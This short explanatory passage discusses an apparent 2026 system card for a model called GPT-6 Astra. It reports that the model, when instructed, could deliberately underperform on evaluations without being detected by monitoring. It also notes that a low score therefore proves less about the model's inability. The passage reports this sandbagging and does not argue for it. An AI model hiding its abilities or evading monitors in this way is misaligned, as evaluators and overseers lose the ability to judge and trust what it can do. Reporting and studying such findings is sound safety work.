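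OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra was able to underperform deliberately in evaluations without detection. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary tests. But it does mean that a low score with no sign of cheating is weaker evidence of inability for Astra than for a model that could not conceal what it was doing.
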